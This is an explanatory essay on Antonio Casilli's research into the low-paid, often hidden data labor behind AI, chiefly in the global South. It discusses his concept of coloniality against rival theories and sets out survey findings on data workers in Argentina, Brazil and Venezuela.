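# Antonio Casilli on coloniality and the global South's data labor for AI

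## What is data work, and who does it?

Data work is the human labor that goes into building and running artificial intelligence. Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in a very large number of examples. People have to supply and label those examples, and later check the program's results. Technology companies usually buy this work from outside suppliers at low prices and seldom mention it to users.

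Antonio Casilli, an Italian sociologist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, has studied data work since 2016 through Digital Platform Labor (DiPLab), a research program he co-founded. He wrote *Waiting for Robots*, which came out in French in 2019 and in English in 2025, and co-wrote the documentary *In the Belly of AI*. He argues that data work flows mainly from the global South (lower-income countries, many of them once colonized) to the global North (higher-income countries). People in countries such as Madagascar and Venezuela do the work, and companies in countries such as France and the United States sell the product. These flows partly follow old imperial ties, a pattern Casilli calls "coloniality".

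### Digital labor and data work

Casilli came to the subject while studying how people used Facebook and MySpace. He told Luciana Leiderfarb, in *AI depends on millions of poor micro-workers*, an interview for the Portuguese weekly Expresso, that he and his colleagues noticed that users' clicks earned money for the companies and also trained AI. He uses the broad term digital labor for any activity by people on digital platforms that adds value, whether the platform pays nothing for it, pays by the task or pays badly. The term covers posting holiday photos as well as driving for Uber. Data work is the part of digital labor that supports AI.

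The usual division of data work into three functions comes from *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020). Paola Tubaro, Casilli's most frequent co-author, and her colleagues collected 908 questionnaires from workers on the French platform Foule Factory, and interviewed workers, clients and platform owners. Through the interviews, they found people working at the start, middle and end of the production chain. They had expected to find them only at the start, feeding data to algorithms.

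Preparation means making and labeling the data from which a system learns. One task on Foule Factory showed workers pictures of salads and asked them to mark the tomatoes, carrots and other ingredients. An unemployed 25-year-old didn't understand the purpose of the task: "I think everyone knows what a tomato is, I hope." A teacher who did it in her spare time worked out that it was for some nutrition software.

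Verification happens after the product is on sale. A transcriber whom the researchers call J. spent six months checking the French version of a voice assistant. She listened to clips of 3 to 15 seconds, compared what she heard with the assistant's transcript, corrected the mistakes, and tagged any background sound that might explain them.

In impersonation, people do by hand what the system is supposed to do by itself. The founders of Julie Desk, a French company selling an automated assistant that schedules meetings by email, answered every request themselves for eight months while they built an algorithm to do it. A student told the researchers about an internship at a start-up that claimed to generate luxury travel recommendations automatically from customers' social media, but passed all the work to people in Madagascar.

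The three functions overlap. Even after Julie Desk had an algorithm, operators corrected about a fifth of its output and approved every reply before it went out. This work is verification, but it sometimes comes close to impersonation. Tubaro and colleagues also argue that the need for data work is permanent. Once software could distinguish a dog from another animal, clients began to order finer labels, down to pixel-by-pixel outlines of objects, and every new product needs someone to check it.

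Casilli says data workers are hidden rather than invisible, because companies deliberately hide them. In *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South Are "the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself"*, an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, he explained why so many of them sign nondisclosure agreements. Companies want to protect unreleased models, and they worry that workers who talk to one another will coordinate their answers and bias the data. Casilli argues that companies also want to keep workers from discovering that they all do the same job and organizing. Faustine Makira, a former data worker in Kenya who appears in the film, reviewed footage of murders and rapes, developed anxiety and depression, and quit. She believes she would go to jail for more than ten years if she named the client.

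### Why the work is easy to send abroad

A task moves from a company in California to a worker's bedroom in Caracas through two separate decisions. In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) start with outsourcing. The lead firm, the company that sells the AI product, keeps its engineers on the payroll and buys data work from outside. It can then impose strict standards on the workers without having to manage them, set their wages or share profits with them.

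Once the work is outside the firm, it can be done almost anywhere because the material consists of files. A job of a million images can be split into a million tasks of a few seconds each, and the person labeling each one needs a computer and an internet connection but no knowledge of the client's technology or plans. This makes workers interchangeable. A marketplace platform is a website, such as Microworkers or Clickworker, that passes small paid tasks from clients to individuals who are not its employees. It can offer each task to whoever will accept the price, and people with low living costs and few other job options will accept a lower one. There are also few large buyers and many sellers, which pushes the price down further.

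Supply chains can be very long. Tubaro and colleagues describe a worker in France who checked a voice assistant for an American lead firm. A Chinese platform held the contract, a Japanese website carried the advertisement, a Spanish subcontractor recruited the worker, and an Italian one managed the work day to day.

This works less well for some tasks. A voice assistant for the French market has to be trained on French accents and the names of French towns, and a worker who removes personal details from French job applications has to know what such an application looks like. For confidential material, lead firms often prefer a contractor with an office and supervised staff to an anonymous crowd. But the office can also be abroad if its staff speak the client's language, which is one way colonial history affects the supply chain.

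### How many data workers are there?

Nobody has a good count of data workers. The most widely circulated figure, 163 million, comes from *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021). It is an estimate of registered profiles on 351 platforms where people sell work online, including profiles of freelance designers and programmers as well as data workers. The researchers found 140 million profiles on 162 of the platforms and used a statistical model to predict another 23 million on the rest. Only about 19 million profiles had ever obtained work, and about 5 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. Surveyed workers used 1.83 platforms on average, and correcting for this double counting reduces the 19 million profiles to about 10 million workers. That estimate is rough because only seven platforms let the researchers see how many members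 had ever worked.

In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) rightly present the figure of 163 million as covering both freelancing and data work, but they call these people, while the original figure is for profiles.

The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (Datta, Chen and colleagues, 2023) estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work, or 4.4 to 12.5 percent of the global labor force. This estimate too includes freelancers. The lower number comes from web scraping and website traffic, and the higher one from an online survey in 17 countries. In the survey-based estimate, gig work is the main activity for 132.5 million people. The rest of the 435 million do it on the side, many of them very little. The report defines a "marginal" gig worker as someone who spends less than ten hours a week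 on gig work and gets less than a quarter of their income from it.

Casilli has not used these numbers consistently. When the World Bank's report appeared, he objected less to its count than to its claim that such work promotes the inclusion of young people, women and the low-skilled (*Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, 2023). In the Expresso interview he compared the 435 million with the world's 28 to 30 million well-paid technology professionals, as if all 435 million produced data for AI. By August 2026 he was "a bit suspicious" of the World Bank's estimates and complained that they were vague. He told Democracy Now! that the number was probably 160 million in 2021 and had grown since.

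The growth is easier to believe than any of the totals. The World Bank's full report cites an earlier estimate of 48 million online workers in 2013. Part of the rise since then reflects better searching, because the World Bank's team made a special effort to find regional platforms that earlier studies had missed. Kässi and colleagues also found that registered accounts had grown much faster than the amount of work people completed. Platform counts can also be too low, because they leave out the staff of contractors and relatives who share one account. For data work alone, Casilli and colleagues estimate that there are about 260,000 workers in France. A comparable world total would require similar estimates for dozens of countries.

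### What the work pays

Data workers earned an average of $3.30 an hour and online freelancers $7.60, according to 2021 figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO) that Casilli and colleagues cite. In the ILO's 2018 survey of five platforms, the best-known comparison between regions, pay averaged $4.70 an hour in North America and $1.33 in Africa. That survey predates ChatGPT and the pandemic, which brought many new workers onto the platforms, so it is a poor guide to what anyone earns in 2026.

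More recent evidence shows how the gap arises, though it does not provide a new average. Some platforms set pay by location. Mindrift, which recruits "AI tutors" in dozens of countries, bases its rates partly on regional cost-of-living indexes, as Kathryn Cleary and Marché Arends reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025). In other cases, the gap arises because countries receive different kinds of tasks. Tubaro and colleagues found Venezuelans solving captchas, the puzzles websites use to screen out bots, for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. At ten seconds each, a thousand captchas take nearly three hours. Many Venezuelans in the study also believed they earned less than Colombians for identical tasks, but the researchers did not measure this.

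Such pay still attracts people because it is in dollars. When Venezuela's bolívar was losing value daily, even a few dollars could be worth more than a local salary. In an extreme case Casilli has described, a company in Madagascar paid its workers in rice, beans and sugar.

### Have experts taken over since ChatGPT?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have advertised data work for lawyers, doctors and physicists, sometimes offering more per hour than a Venezuelan captcha solver earns from a month of evening work. If experts in rich countries now did most of the work, Casilli's description of data workers as poor and from the global South would be out of date.

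In the interview *Behind every algorithm*, Casilli grants that AI companies have hired some specialists, but he calls them a small minority whose visibility is merely a communication strategy aimed at investors. He says most data workers are still badly paid people doing fragmented tasks. They are mainly between 18 and 35 and have far more education than the tasks require. He adds that educated data workers are not new, since over ten years of research he has met people with doctorates who were training simple image recognition systems.

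Cleary and Arends supply Casilli's best evidence. Between March and July 2025 they recorded 5,770 job advertisements from Mindrift in 62 countries and found only 238 different titles. They explain in GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype* that grouping the advertisements by identical requirements and descriptions left 144 distinct roles. Workers who passed the tests described going weeks or months without a task. Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan data worker, told Cleary and Arends that data labelers with doctorates earn the same as the others.

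This shows that the number of advertisements exaggerates the demand for experts. It is harder to establish whether the advertisements are meant to impress investors. Mindrift says it posts the same role in many regions so that people there can apply. On its website, it promises clients a ready pool of vetted specialists, which suggests that it wants to impress customers at least as much as shareholders.

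Companies also have a technical reason to hire experts, which Casilli's account leaves out. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), the Chinese technology writer 科技迷M (2026) points out that a model can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertising text. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. Each task can take hours.

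Some data work pays well. Mercor, a start-up that three 19-year-olds from the San Francisco Bay Area founded in 2023, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company offered from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, and that it claimed to pay $86 an hour on average and about $2 million a day in total. Mercor has since raised those claims to $90 and more than $4 million. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe the same boom at a competitor, Handshake. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) draws on records of over 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals at micro1, another American platform, who earned more per hour there than in their main jobs.

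Casilli is probably still right about headcount. Thirty thousand people a week is a small number compared with the millions who regularly find work online, even allowing for the freelancers among those millions. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) also attributes most of the labor behind AI to underpaid platform workers, although the well-paid minority it compares them with are engineers and data scientists, not expert annotators.

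Measuring by spending gives a different result. At $90 an hour, $4 million a day pays for about 44,000 hours of expert work, or 5,500 people working eight-hour days. At the ILO's $3.30, the same sum would pay for more than 150,000 ordinary data workers. If Mercor's figures are anywhere near correct, one company is spending too much on experts for it to be merely for show, and "communication strategy" is too dismissive a description.

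Highly paid data workers still lack job security. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees among these workers. One of them, whom 科技迷M calls Katya, is a former journalist and marketer who lost her marketing work to AI and then joined a Mercor project. She had to install monitoring software and never learned whose model she was training. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

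The good jobs are also not open to everyone who could do them. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 openings with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Of these, 96 percent were remote, but only 18 percent were open to applicants worldwide.

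## Why does Casilli speak of coloniality and not colonialism?

A person can do data work from almost anywhere, but where they live still affects which tasks they get and how much they earn. In *Digital Labor Studies Go Global*, Casilli (2017) considered calling this colonialism but chose "coloniality", meaning patterns of power that began under colonial rule and have outlasted it. He also called for a "digital decolonial turn", in which digital labor researchers would use this concept to make unrecognized work visible.

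### What the 2017 article covers

The article came out five years before ChatGPT and covers much more than data work. Casilli sorts digital labor by type of platform. On-demand platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo sell rides and deliveries. "Microwork" platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk pay for small tasks, sometimes a cent each. Social media companies make money from users' posts and records of their clicks. "Smart" platforms collect data from connected objects such as fitness trackers and energy meters.

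On all these platforms, people produce data that a company can use or sell, often without anyone calling it work. Casilli compares people who solve Google's picture puzzles to get into a website with people who label pictures on Mechanical Turk. Both do much the same thing for a machine, but only the Mechanical Turk workers get paid. Because his subject includes Facebook users in Paris as well as data workers in Manila, he needs a concept that applies in both places.

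Casilli argues that technology companies have long used race and gender to justify low pay, by describing some people as naturally suited to a task or as needing whatever job they can get. MicroSourcing, an outsourcing firm in the Philippines, advertised its workers to Western clients as "virtual captives". Formal jobs are also scarce in much of the world. According to International Labour Organization figures that Casilli cites, only half of the world's labor force had formal employment, and only a fifth did in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

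Casilli's evidence for the direction of trade comes from oDesk, an online freelancing platform that later became part of Upwork. In *Digital labour and development*, Graham, Hjorth and Lehdonvirta (2017) analyzed the platform's records of all 61,447 projects completed in March 2013. Of the twenty countries that bought the most work, only Malaysia and India were not high-income. Workers in low-income countries, especially India and the Philippines, did most of the work. Casilli concludes that the global North buys digital labor from the global South.

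That is broadly correct, but the detailed figures include exceptions. Lehdonvirta, Barnard and colleagues (2014), in *Online labour markets*, had already used the same records to rank countries by the value of their trade. The United States made about two-thirds of the purchases among the top twenty buyers, but it was also the third-largest seller. Formerly communist countries in Europe and the Caucasus, led by Ukraine and Russia, made about a fifth of the sales among the top twenty sellers. None of them had been an overseas colony of the buying countries. The platform also handled bookkeeping, graphic design and software projects, so its records are only indirect evidence about data work.

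### Imperialism, slavery and data colonialism

Other theorists use stronger words than coloniality. Christian Fuchs, a media theorist whom Casilli discusses at length, calls the global organization of digital labor imperialism. He counts miners and assembly workers as digital laborers too, because nobody can post or label anything without a device, and devices require mines and factories. In his account, multinational companies spread production across countries, play the workers against one another, and keep a growing share of the income as profit. This explanation has the advantage of identifying profit as the reason companies move work.

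Jack Linchuan Qiu, who studies labor in China, goes further with the term "iSlavery". He documented human rights abuses, illness and suicides among workers at Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, and compared the system to the Atlantic slave trade. Qiu argues that governments and corporations work together to keep such workers dependent. The comparison also implies a political demand for abolition.

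The most developed colonial theory appeared after Casilli's article. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias introduced their version of "data colonialism" in papers and a 2019 book, *The Costs of Connection*. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2022), they insist that they mean the term literally. Colonialism began with the seizure of land, resources and labor, and the resulting wealth helped industrial capitalism develop. Cotton plantations also pioneered close control of workers. Couldry and Mejias argue that companies are now seizing a new resource, human life in the form of data, and that this may prepare the way for a new stage of capitalism, as the original landgrab did.

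Segura and Waisbord, two critics of Couldry and Mejias, object that data collection lacks the brutal violence of colonial rule and that "data extractivism" describes it well enough. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonizers' methods always varied, and that law and supposedly scientific record-keeping often replaced force. In their view, the belief of a few that they had a right to the world's resources stayed the same.

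This is a fair answer to the point about violence, but it makes the concept very broad. If colonialism requires neither conquest nor foreign rule, much large-scale appropriation qualifies. Couldry and Mejias accept that data colonialism can happen anywhere, though they expect it to do more harm where older colonial inequalities persist. The theory is therefore more useful for understanding people whose data companies collect than people whom companies pay to label data.

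Much of the disagreement with Casilli comes from different definitions of colonialism. He defines it as an empire's political and economic sovereignty over a colony, which no platform has. Couldry and Mejias define it by the taking of resources, and platforms take resources every day.

### The three pitfalls

Casilli finds the colonial comparisons of his time "too bold and too tame". They rely on the shock value of terrible events but establish only a loose resemblance to them. He describes three ways they go wrong.

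The "neocolonialism" pitfall is to treat every unequal relation between countries as colonial, which trivializes what colonized people went through. Casilli says that in a real case of neocolonialism, Western-style institutions would be set up in former colonies, a colonial language and Western ways of organizing knowledge and work would replace local ones, and mixed cultures and identities would form. He saw little evidence of this in platform work. He also noted that France and Spain, which once ruled large empires, bought little online labor, while the United States was buying from Pakistan and Ukraine, which had been outside its traditional sphere of influence.

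The point about France and Spain is weak because oDesk's interface and its clients' project descriptions had to be in English. France ranked ninth among oDesk's buyers and Spain sixteenth, and each spent less than 2 percent of what the United States did, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn that people who wanted to do business in other languages may have gone elsewhere. A French company looking for French speakers had little reason to use oDesk, and later fieldwork found such companies buying data work in French-speaking Africa.

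The same ranking could even support a colonial reading. Britain was the fourth-largest buyer, and three of the six largest sellers, India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, had been under British rule. The Philippines, the second-largest seller, had been an American colony. This doesn't prove a connection either, because the ranking doesn't show which countries traded with each other. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggested that later research should examine ties between colonizers and colonized, but Casilli used their figures as if they had already examined those ties.

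Casilli uses "dualism" to mean separating digital work from the material world, as if the global South supplied minerals and factory labor while the North handled information. He rightly objects that this view ignores the information industries of poorer countries. But his criticism fits Fuchs and Qiu poorly, because both insist that mines, factories and platforms belong to a single system, as Casilli's own summaries of their work make clear.

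"Orientalism", a term Edward Said made famous, here means treating formerly colonized countries as passive and unchanging. Casilli points out that people in these countries also run platforms and make things online. The Chinese task platform Witmart had an estimated 7 million registered users. He cites Payal Arora's argument that poor internet users take part in online creativity and leisure about as much as anyone else, and are about as exposed to data extraction.

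This is his best objection to accounts that treat the West as the only actor and everyone else as its victims. It is less fair to Qiu, who wants workers in China and elsewhere to free themselves. Couldry and Mejias accept the warning about orientalism. They praise Mirca Madianou, who writes about "technocolonialism" in humanitarian aid, for avoiding orientalism by describing how people in the global South resist.

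### What coloniality means

The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano developed the concept of coloniality in an essay first published in Spanish in 1989. He argued that European colonizers ranked peoples by race and presented their own view of the world as universal reason, and that formal independence did not undo this. He also described how the world market could draw in many kinds of work, including small independent production. Casilli applies this to platforms. A data worker with a laptop is formally her own boss and does not live under colonial rule, but companies in other countries set the terms on which she sells her work.

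Casilli quotes the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres, who defines coloniality as long-standing patterns of power that came out of colonialism and shape culture, work, relations between people and the production of knowledge "well beyond the strict limits of colonial administrations". Maldonado-Torres adds that people absorb these patterns. The patterns affect what people hope for and think they deserve, as well as what they earn.

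Casilli believes that coloniality avoids all three pitfalls. It doesn't trivialize colonial history, he says, because it refers to a lasting disposition rather than a repetition of the past. It overcomes dualism by making hidden work visible, which connects physical and digital production. It avoids orientalism because it deals with how people's identities and feelings change, and encourages them to reflect on their own situation.

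The answer to orientalism is convincing, at least if researchers do listen to the people concerned. The answer to dualism is weaker, since Fuchs connects miners to programmers without mentioning coloniality. The answer to neocolonialism makes it harder to say which facts about the past Casilli's concept depends on. He criticizes others for neglecting the specifics of colonial history, but he protects his own concept by separating it from "the precise historical patterns of the colonial past".

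### What would count against it?

Casilli writes that coloniality is part of how both Western and non-Western people see themselves. His examples include American prisoners doing data entry and young Black girls whose dance videos earn money for media companies. If coloniality also operates within the United States, the theory fits both tasks sent from the United States to the Philippines and tasks sent from one American state to another.

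Supply chains between countries of the global South also fit the idea of coloniality. In *Labor-atories of Digital Economies* (2025), Rafael Grohmann, a Brazilian researcher based in Canada, describes one that the journalist Paulo Victor Ribeiro uncovered. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, outsourced transcription to a company in Pakistan, which subcontracted the work to Brazilians for $0.70 an hour. No empire ever linked these three countries. A defender of coloniality could say that colonial history made Brazilian labor cheap, but that explanation would apply to almost any poor country.

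Simpler explanations account for much of the trade. In an interview published as *Platform Labor* (Casilli and Chen, 2022), Casilli himself said that companies tend to send image tasks, which anyone can do, to the countries with the cheapest labor.

Economists have tested such explanations with gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from factors such as size and distance. Van Slageren, Herrmann and Frenken (2022), in *Is the online gig economy beyond national reach?*, applied one to 28,539 hirings between 26 European countries on a platform for skilled freelancers. Clients tended to hire in countries that had lower wages, were nearby or shared their language. Differences in laws and culture had hardly any effect.

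Personal ties also affect where employers hire. *Digital Labor Markets and Global Talent Flows* (Horton, Kerr and Stanton, 2017) reviews earlier research on oDesk, which found that employers of Indian origin were much more likely than others to hire in India. Applicants did not know the employers' ethnicity, so this pattern was probably due to the employers' choices. Employers whose first contract in India went well were also over 11 percent more likely to choose India for the next one than those whose first contract there went badly. Trade between two countries can therefore keep growing after the original reason for it has gone, whether or not that reason was colonial. But Horton and colleagues think the Indian diaspora is too small to have contributed much to the market's growth.

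None of this refutes Casilli. The European study could not test the effect of overseas empires, and it covered skilled freelancing. Wages and language also can't simply be treated as alternatives to colonial history. People in Madagascar speak French because France colonized the island, so an effect that a model attributes to "common language" may be a colonial one. Coloniality could explain why wages are low and languages are shared, even if wages and languages explain where the tasks go.

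Researchers would need to compare places with different histories to make that more than a description. They could test whether former colonies get more work from their former rulers than equally poor countries with the same language do. They could also test whether clients pay workers from former colonies less than equally qualified workers from poor countries that were never colonies.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues come close to making the pay comparison. They found that foreign contractors on oDesk charged about 44 percent of what domestic ones did for the same type of job, with the same experience and ratings. They attribute this gap largely to a "liability of foreignness", meaning that clients find it harder to judge or trust someone who works under unfamiliar institutions. Casilli might see the old ranking of peoples in it. The estimate cannot show which explanation is right, because it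 groups Canadians working for American clients with Bangladeshis.

Few authors have answered Casilli's article directly. Couldry and Mejias summarize it favorably but don't consider whether their own theory falls into the neocolonialism pitfall. Segura and Waisbord were criticizing data colonialism when they argued for a plainer term, but their argument also applies to Casilli. If wages, language and weak labor protection explain where data work goes, he needs to show what the word "coloniality" adds. His most specific answer is that companies use racial and gender stereotypes to make low pay look natural. Researchers could test this, for example by studying how platforms advertise their workers and whether clients then offer them less. But the 2017 article supports it mainly with other scholars' work and striking cases such as "virtual captives".

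### From "invisible" to "hidden"

Casilli sees the main purpose of studying digital labor as making invisible work visible. He expects this to have political effects. If factory workers and platform users could see that they contribute to the same products, they might organize together.

By 2026 Casilli had changed his vocabulary from "invisible" to "hidden". He made this correction at the start of the interview *Behind every algorithm*, because anyone who meets data workers in Madagascar, Kenya or Brazil can see what they do. He told Democracy Now! that one purpose of their nondisclosure agreements is to "shut them up", so that workers who are asked will deny that they help to produce AI.

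The new word suits data workers better, and it changes what should be done. Researchers can help make invisible work visible by describing it, but if companies hide the work by contract, somebody also has to change the contracts. "Invisible" still suits the unpaid users discussed in much of the 2017 article. They don't have to sign an agreement before they solve Google's puzzles, and most of them have never thought of it as work.

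But the change does little to support the colonial argument. Companies also impose secrecy on well-paid data workers in rich countries, and they would want to protect their products from competitors even if there were no colonial past.

### Who gets to describe the work?

Casilli ends his article with Maldonado-Torres's demand that a decolonial turn include "the critical reflections of the 'invisible' people themselves". He told Democracy Now! that he and his colleagues had reached more than 4,000 workers in over 30 countries through surveys, interviews and observation. The workers' accounts are central to this research, but it meets the demand only in part because academics still choose most of the questions and write up the answers.

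The Data Workers' Inquiry goes further by making data workers the researchers. They decide which problems matter, question their colleagues and choose how to publish what they learn. The project's website presents inquiries by 19 workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan wrote about trauma and drug dependency among content moderators in Nairobi. Alexis Chávez reported that Mechanical Turk pays some workers in Amazon gift cards, which ties them to the company and is especially hard on people in countries with unstable finances. Wilington Shitawa drew a comic about working for two outsourcing companies, Sama and CloudFactory.

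People who do the job notice things that an outside researcher might not think to ask about. But nineteen inquiries cannot show how common a problem is, so the project complements surveys like Casilli's but cannot replace them.

Grohmann raises a related objection, that scholars in rich countries often treat Latin America as merely a place to collect data, while assuming that theories from London or New York apply everywhere. His example is the "gig economy". As a young researcher, he thought Brazil was a special case because short-term work had long been normal there. After talking to colleagues from China, India and South Africa, he concluded that the unusual countries were the few rich ones that had enjoyed secure jobs and welfare states and had only recently begun to lose them.

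Casilli's article partly escapes this criticism, since its central idea comes from a Peruvian. But Grohmann argues that Latin American thought offers much more than decolonial theory. He prefers to speak of imperialism, though he considers the two approaches complementary. He recommends Marxist dependency theory, which Ruy Mauro Marini and others developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Marini argued that poorer countries lose value whenever they trade with richer ones, and that their employers make up the loss by paying workers less than it costs to live. Applying this to data work would mean tracing how much of an AI product's price reaches the people who labeled its data, and comparing their pay with local living costs.

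## What did the comparison of Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela find?

Platforms seldom disclose who works for them or what those people earn, so comparing data workers' pay with local living costs requires asking the workers. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) did this in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela for *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*. Most Argentinians in the study used data work to supplement other income with dollars. Many Brazilians did it because they lacked a steady job or had children to look after, and most Venezuelans depended on it for their living.

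### How the researchers reached the workers

The researchers posted a questionnaire as a paid task on Microworkers, with more than 100 questions about income, education, family and work. They ran it in Spanish in December 2020 and January 2021, and again on Clickworker in spring 2022 to check whether the pandemic had distorted the answers. They concluded that lockdowns had pushed people onto the platforms, and that in Argentina and Venezuela the bad economy then kept them there. They ran a Portuguese version on Microworkers in January 2023. In all, 220 people responded from Argentina, 214 from Venezuela and 477 from Brazil. The researchers also interviewed 15 Argentinians, 22 Venezuelans and 15 Brazilians.

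These samples cannot be treated as representative, because nobody has a list or reliable description of the whole population of data workers. The survey reached only people who used one of two platforms, saw the task while it was open and thought it worth their time. It missed anyone who worked only on platforms that are closed to outside clients. The Brazilian answers are also up to two years newer than the others.

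The respondents all answered nearly the same questions, so the comparison between countries is still more trustworthy than any single percentage. A gap of two or three points is not meaningful, but some of the gaps are much larger.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Data work is the main source of income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
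| Earnings go mainly on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | US$83 | US$112 | US$70 |

### Argentina: dollars as a hedge

Prices in Argentina rose so fast that real wages fell by 19 percent between December 2020 and 2023. The government restricted the purchase of foreign currency, and people turned to parallel markets, where a dollar bought on average 98 percent more pesos in 2022 than at the official rate. A platform worker who exchanged $83 in earnings there got almost twice as many pesos as a bank would have given.

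More than half of the Argentinian respondents saved what they earned. Half had another job, and only 7 percent of those in salaried jobs relied mainly on data tasks. The average registered employee earned $614 a month at the parallel exchange rate, so the $83 a month from data tasks could usefully supplement a salary but not replace it. A third of respondents earned almost nothing.

Getting the money also took some skill. Workers needed digital wallets or cryptocurrency accounts, and an informal money changer if they wanted pesos. Tubaro and colleagues point out that young men, who make up most of the respondents, are also the most likely to use digital investment platforms in Argentina. In their view, data work there is mostly a sideline for the better-off. Half of the unemployed respondents depended on it, but that is only about 14 people.

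### Brazil: informal work and childcare

Brazil's currency was steadier, so well-off Brazilians had less reason to do small tasks for dollars. Nearly two in five respondents were unemployed, outside the labor force or in informal work, meaning paid work outside labor law and social protection. Half had held at least two informal jobs. Their households lived on $359 a month on average, almost a third below the national figure.

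Almost two-thirds of the women had children in their care, compared with less than half of the men, and the women spent nearly 40 percent more time on housework and care. Data work can fit around these duties. Women tended to log in many times a day for short stretches, while men usually did the work after their main job. The women earned slightly more, partly because they logged in more often. But nearly two in five of them had no other income of their own, about twice the share among men.

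Brazilian respondents earned an average of $112 a month and worked an average of 15.5 hours a week, or about 67 hours a month, which works out to roughly $1.70 an hour. This rate is imprecise because a few people with very high earnings or very long hours, who may not be the same people, raise the averages. Four-fifths of respondents did fewer than ten tasks a month, and 28 percent said they had not earned enough to spend on anything, so the typical respondent probably worked much less than 15.5 hours a week and earned much less than $112 a month.

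At $1.70 an hour, a 40-hour week would bring in about $290 a month, slightly more than the Brazilian minimum wage (about $256, based on the study's household figures). The hourly rate is therefore less of a problem than the shortage of tasks and the lack of benefits. Clients post work during their own business hours, and more than a quarter of the Brazilians started in the early morning to get it.

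### Venezuela: does data work pay better than a local job?

Falling oil prices, political instability and sanctions had wrecked Venezuela's economy by the time of the survey. Three-quarters of the Venezuelan respondents lived mainly on data work, and half did more than 20 tasks a month. Many had degrees in engineering or computing. Tubaro and colleagues call this a "virtual brain drain", because these graduates stay in the country but spend their working days on small tasks for foreign clients. They use their education mainly to get around power cuts, old computers and currency restrictions, and to write code that lets them work faster than their competitors.

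The study's own figures don't support its claim that even the smallest tasks compare favorably with local wages. Respondents earned an average of $70 a month, about half the average Venezuelan wage of $138 that the study cites. Captchas pay $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand, so a worker would have to solve between 92,000 and 276,000 of them to earn $138. At ten seconds each, that would take about 256 hours a month at the higher rate, or nearly 60 hours a week. At the lower rate it would take 767 hours, which is more than there are in a month.

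The claim is more plausible if "local wages" means the minimum wage. That was below $20 a month in 2021, according to a household survey cited in *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024). By 2023 it had fallen below $4, according to *Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere*, a column by Juana Torres, who co-authored the three-country study. A retired oil worker called Melba told Posada that her pension was worth about a dollar a month, which would not buy half a dozen eggs (*Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*).

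Two other things narrow the gap. The $138 figure comes from a 2023 source, and the average wage may have been lower when the Venezuelans filled in the questionnaire, which was earlier. More than a third of them also did fewer than ten tasks a month, which lowers the $70 average. Data work clearly paid better than a minimum-wage job or a pension, and it paid in dollars, but the study does not establish that it paid better than an average job.

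Data work in Venezuela did not pay enough to feed a family. Torres puts the cost of the basic food basket in 2023 at $494 a month. Workers also lost part of their pay to fees charged by the digital wallets and local brokers that converted it into bolívars. Posada found that some kept their savings in cryptocurrency, which protected them from inflation but could suddenly lose value.

### The quota and mutual aid

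So many Venezuelans joined that they made up nearly three-quarters of the workforce on some platforms. One platform responded with a temporary quota that, according to interviews by Tubaro and colleagues, gave Venezuelans access to only 10 percent of the tasks in its international projects. The platform wanted a more diverse workforce and considered Venezuelans' work unsatisfactory.

The wish for diversity is understandable, since data from a single country can make a poor training set. The complaint about quality is harder to judge. The researchers blame the mistakes on unstable electricity, slow connections and outdated computers, though mistakes make the data worse for the client whatever their cause. But a quota by nationality also excluded Venezuelans whose work was good, and the researchers saw nothing like it in any other Latin American country. It affected people with slow connections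 most, because the quota was often filled before they could submit their work. Some workers wrote scripts to get around it. Others used virtual private networks to appear to be in a neighboring country, although they could lose their accounts and unpaid earnings if the platform noticed.

Venezuelans competed fiercely for tasks, but they also helped one another more than any other nationality in the survey. According to Torres, 41 percent had heard about the work from someone they knew, compared with 18 percent across Latin America. A Facebook group that workers set up in 2019 had 3,632 members by 2023. Its members explained tasks to each other, wrote tutorials and chatted about their lives while they waited for work. Posada describes similar help offline from relatives and neighbors, and found families who shared a single account.

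This solidarity seldom turned into protest. Members of the groups that Torres observed did not discuss their working conditions or consider forming a union. She later studied the same networks with Tubaro, publishing under her full surname, Torres Cierpe. Their paper, *Uninvited Protagonists* (Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025), found that workers used their contacts mainly to cope with the platforms' demands and bend the rules in their favor, and only occasionally to resist. People who depend on a platform for food have good reason to be careful, especially when it can close their account without explanation.

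### Posada and "platform extractivism"

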